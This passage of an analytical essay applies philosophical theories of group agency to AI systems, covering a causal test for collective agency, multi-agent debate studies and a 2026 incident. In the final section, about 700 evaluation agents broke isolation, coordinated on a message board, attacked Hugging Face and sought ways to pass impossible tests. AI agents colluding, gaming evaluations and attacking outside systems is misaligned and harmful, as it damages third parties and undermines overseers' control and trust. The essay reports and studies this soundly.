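Registration alone can't guarantee this result, because an A-corp could be as empty as a shelf company. Competition doesn't remove every conflict either, as the bicycle company's inconsistent pricing rules illustrate. The incentives also depend on lasting goals. An AI that wants only to finish today's task may not care if its A-corp loses everything tomorrow. Linking an A-corp to a human owner is easier, because it requires only an accurate register and a certificate that nobody can forge or steal.

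Suppose Anna's two branches had been looking for an office on behalf of an A-corp. If only the station branch had permission to sign a lease, the canal landlord would have no contract with the A-corp. If both branches had permission and both signed, the A-corp would owe rent on two offices, and its manager would have reason to make the branches consult each other next time.

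## When many AI agents make up one agent

If two AI systems working for the same A-corp start consulting each other before either signs a lease, they may have become one agent or still be two agents that cooperate well. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test based only on behaviour, which is whether we can predict what a group does by treating it as a single decision-maker with a goal. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, except that the predictions must also hold when someone intervenes and changes the circumstances. Such a test would be useful partly because several simple AI systems might accidentally form a larger agent with goals that none of them has.

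### Two models of the same group

The test compares a detailed model, in which each member makes its own decisions, with a simpler model that has fewer decision-makers. Both models are **causal games**, which are diagrams of who decides what, what each decision affects, and what each decision-maker is trying to achieve. Every item in the diagram has a rule. The rule for a chance event, such as whether a customer buys a bicycle, is a probability. The rule for a decision is a policy, which may change when other rules change.

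The simpler model is an **abstraction** of the detailed one if the two give each outcome the same probability, both when nobody intervenes and after any intervention that can be translated from one model to the other. A model of a company that predicted its prices only while the price of steel stayed the same would fail this test.

In this framework, an agent is a decision-maker whose policy is always rational for some goal, usually in the sense that no other policy would do better given everyone else's policies. By this definition alone, a brick would count as an agent, one that is equally satisfied with every outcome. A **non-trivial agent** must also change its policy in at least some circumstances. An ordinary thermostat fails this condition, because if someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. The condition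 therefore gives the functional account a principled way to exclude thermostats, which it otherwise has trouble doing.

### An actor and a critic

Some learning systems have two parts: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward each action will bring. Suppose the bicycle company uses such a system to decide which of two emails to send to its customers, and the reward is a sale.

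1. Email A brings 30 per cent of customers into the shop, and email B brings 60 per cent.
2. Half of the customers who visit buy something, as do 10 per cent of those who stay at home.
3. The critic's goal is to predict accurately. Its best prediction is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22 sales for each copy of A, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 for each copy of B.
4. The actor's goal is to get a high prediction from the critic, so it sends B.

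Neither part has sales as its goal. The critic would do equally well by correctly predicting no sales, and the actor would do well if the critic made a high but false prediction. But together they choose the email that sells more. If the shop then runs low on stock and only 5 per cent of visitors buy, the critic's best predictions become 0.085 for A and 0.07 for B, and the actor switches to A. Someone who thought of the system as one agent trying to maximise sales would have predicted both choices without knowing that it had two parts.

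Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this works for any such system that makes a single decision. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had suggested the single-agent description in 2023 without explaining what justified it. The question was puzzling because a standard way of reading incentives from these diagrams implied that neither part had an incentive to influence whether customers visited the shop, although the whole system seemed to have one.

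The proof assumes that the critic always makes the best possible prediction. A real critic learns from experience, so the system might keep sending B for some time after the stock ran low. The simpler model also leaves the critic out, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic. If a hacker made the critic overrate A, we would need the two-part description to explain why sales fell.

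### When a shared goal isn't enough

Two agents with the same goal can still fail the test for being one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues use a game like the one facing Gold's two judges. Suppose the result is worth 2 points if both judges use the new legal test, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if they differ. If both are using the old test, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so they may stay with it. A single agent choosing for both would always choose the new test. The detailed model therefore allows two outcomes where the simpler one allows only one, so the judges remain two agents.

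The two judges would pass if each assumed the other would adapt, because both would then choose the new test. This fits Gold's view that it matters how participants reason as well as what they want. But it also means two judges could count as one agent even if they had no way of deciding anything else together. Whether a group passes also depends largely on which interventions the model includes. The rescuers on the beach might pass if the model covers only one swimmer on one afternoon. They would probably fail if it also included the variations Pettit imagines, for which the group has no plan.

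The framework can also rule out agency. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its members ever changes its policy when rules elsewhere change, and if the simpler model keeps every distinction among the things the members respond to. For example, a hundred traffic lights running on fixed programmes don't become an agent, even if traffic flows smoothly.

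Without the requirement to keep every distinction, a fixed rule can look like a changing one. For example, a barrier might open for lorries but not for cars. If the simpler model records only that a vehicle arrived, the barrier will seem to open more readily on days with more lorries.

The numbers in a trained language model don't change while people use it, but the model can act differently when it receives text showing that its circumstances have changed. We could describe this as a new policy, or as the same policy responding to new text. The proof seems to exclude a group of such models only under the second description.

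### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried an approximate version of the test on a simulated world of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffers from the world's total pollution. Each country's citizens decide how much it will pollute using some voting rule. The researchers reduced citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own preferences.

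The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 of these interventions to predict how changes in the citizens would change their country's preferences. They then tested it on 500 new interventions, comparing its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the level of pollution from before any intervention.

| Voting rule | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
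|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the VCG rule, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, citizens report their preferences and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. Payments give citizens a reason to report honestly. The simpler model was guaranteed in principle to fit well here, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives the country preferences of exactly the form the model assumes. The result for median voting is more interesting because there was no such guarantee.

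Under the random dictator rule, a lottery picks one citizen, whose preferences then determine the country's choice. At any moment, such a country is as unified as the person in charge, but it lacks a set of preferences that lasts from one draw to the next. Its choice also reflects luck, since nobody could forecast it accurately without knowing who would win the lottery.

The simulation shows that a voting rule can affect how useful it is to treat a country as an agent, but not that we have to treat it as one, as List's argument requires. A formula based on the citizens' average tastes might have predicted pollution levels just as well without mentioning a country's goals. The countries also voted on a single number, so they never faced the connected questions that produce the discursive dilemma.

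A test based only on behaviour may also count too many things as agents. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that even a market, whose buyers and sellers have different objectives, might count as a collective agent. List would object that no one could find a goal inside the market itself.

The researchers discuss how the framework might apply to language models, but they did not run the simulation on them. For example, the framework might be used to check whether two AI systems that are supposed to argue against each other are in fact working together.

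### What groups of language models agree on

Researchers often have several language models discuss a problem before giving one answer. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) finds that most of these groups settle on the answer by majority vote, by letting one model act as judge, or by continuing until none disagrees. Tillmann argues from Arrow's theorem, which is about combining people's rankings, that no optimal procedure exists. This seems too pessimistic for questions with a correct answer, since we can count how often each procedure finds it. List and Pettit's theorem is a more relevant warning, because agents that design a website together have to answer many connected questions, and majority votes on these can conflict.

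Letting one model decide avoids such conflicts. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, a 2026 paper, a representative agent reads the others' answers and must form "a single, coherent conclusion". This gives the group something like Pettit's authorised voice. But if the representative is free to ignore the other agents, its own beliefs alone may explain the conclusion, as a senior judge's beliefs explain the rulings of a court that always defers to her.

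Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, examines questions that have no single correct answer. The evidence comes from 1,980 discussions, each among five agents, on 12 topics that human citizens' assemblies had considered. Flechtner measures whether the participants' agreement about reasons matches their agreement about policies:

1. Before and after the discussion, each participant rates a list of considerations and ranks a list of policies.
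2. For each pair of participants, one calculates how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings correlate.
3. One takes the difference between these two correlations, averages it over all pairs, doubles it and subtracts the result from 1.

If two people's ratings of reasons have a correlation of 0.8 and their rankings of policies have a correlation of 0.7, they score 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If the correlation between their rankings is only 0.2, they score −0.2, because they share most of their reasons but draw different conclusions. A high score shows that people's disagreements about policies match their disagreements about reasons, but not that the group has a single view. Even two opponents can score 1 if they disagree about both to exactly the same degree.

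The models' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but their scores improved only slightly, and mostly on practical rather than ethically contested questions. The groups started with about a third of the diversity of opinion of human assemblies. The models' views moved further apart during deliberation, although people's views usually move closer together. Giving the agents different personas did not make them behave more like people.

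Because the models lack diversity, agreement among them is weak evidence of group agency. If Anna asks ten copies of a model which flat to rent and they all recommend the one near the station, their agreement may only reflect their shared training. It doesn't show that they would notice a conflict between their answers or do anything about it.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that discussion among models improved their collective judgement more than combining their separate answers could, provided the models came from different families. Discussion also improved the individual models' judgements. Flechtner doubts that mixing model families produces the kind of diversity found among people, but the two results may apply to different kinds of question.

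A group that becomes more accurate through discussion may still not be an agent. A class of pupils, for example, can learn from a discussion and then disperse. A more informative test would be to give three AI agents the judges' contract case, let them vote, and ask them to draft an order based on the result. If they noticed that their votes conflicted, resolved the conflict and kept to their decision in the next case, they would be doing much of what Pettit requires of a group agent.

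### Seven hundred agents and one attack

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a cybersecurity test that each was supposed to complete in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated through a shared message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the AI evaluation organisation METR. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

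Hundreds of similar systems could attack the same target without acting jointly, just as the people in Searle's example each run for shelter from the rain independently. Most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, and Greenblatt's (2026) summary attributes only about 5 per cent of it to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. So the agents might have made similar choices simply because they were alike.

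But they also divided up the work. They assigned tasks to one another and used labels such as "owner", "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other. When one agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher, another objected on ethical grounds, and the first decided not to. This looks like the meshing of plans that Bratman describes. Gilbert could point to a message that urged an agent to take part in a risky experiment and ended "please honor commit". The sender apparently thought the other agent owed the group something.

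It is less clear that all 700 were acting together. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as wanting information about how the test would be scored, 25 as having received an assignment or dividing the labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. The categories overlap, and the researchers did not check the classifications in detail. Some of the agents may have joined mainly for their own purposes. But if AI agents can have intentions, those that assigned and accepted work seem to have been acting jointly.

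Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says that the agents "built an organization". There is some evidence for this. The agent that started the message board passed its work to a successor with more resources, which then gave assignments to many others. Investigators sampled the records of 30 agents and found that nine had received work traceable to this successor. The agents pursued several approaches at once and redirected their efforts when a new opportunity appeared. They also did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, although this is evidence of what they could do together rather than of a common mind.

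The agents were loosely organised. While the main coordinator was active, it sent only about 10 per cent of all assignments, and other agents sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict. No agent or procedure seems to have had the authority to speak for everyone. The veto shows that one agent could influence another, but not that the group had a rule for settling disagreements. By the morning of 12 July many agents' runs had ended, including those of every central attack coordinator the investigators had identified, and work on the attack declined sharply. A lack of useful results contributed to the decline, so we can't tell how well the group would have survived the loss of its coordinators alone.

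The group did have something that functioned like a belief. The agents thought that the test's scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers. This was apparently false, but it guided their work for days. The case differs from the three judges' verdict, however, because many individual agents believed the same thing, so a deflationist can say that "the group believed it" is only shorthand for what those agents believed.

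Some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. One reasoned, "We should obey collective." In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) remarks that the agents did not free-ride and often helped when they had nothing to gain. A reader commenting on the essay doubts that "rogue agency" is the best description and suggests that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. That explains much of the cooperation, but not why an agent would give up its own chance of passing to help others.

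We can explain these sacrifices without treating the group as an agent with a goal of its own. Some agents thought they had little left to lose. Others may have cared about helping their peers, as a person can care about colleagues without being part of a larger mind.

The causal test could help decide between these explanations, but one reconstructed episode is not enough evidence. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI to analyse the records, and it was often unreliable. Researchers would need to rerun a harmless version of the situation many times. They could remove the coordinator in some runs, and in others correct the false belief about scoring or reward agents only for their own success. They could then see whether a model with a single decision-maker predicted how the agents responded.

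They would also have to decide which agents to include. One agent on the message board recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part, and many others never received an assignment from the main coordinator. If any collective agent existed, it may have been a few dozen agents working closely on one project, rather than the 700 who joined the attack or the 1,200 who used the board.
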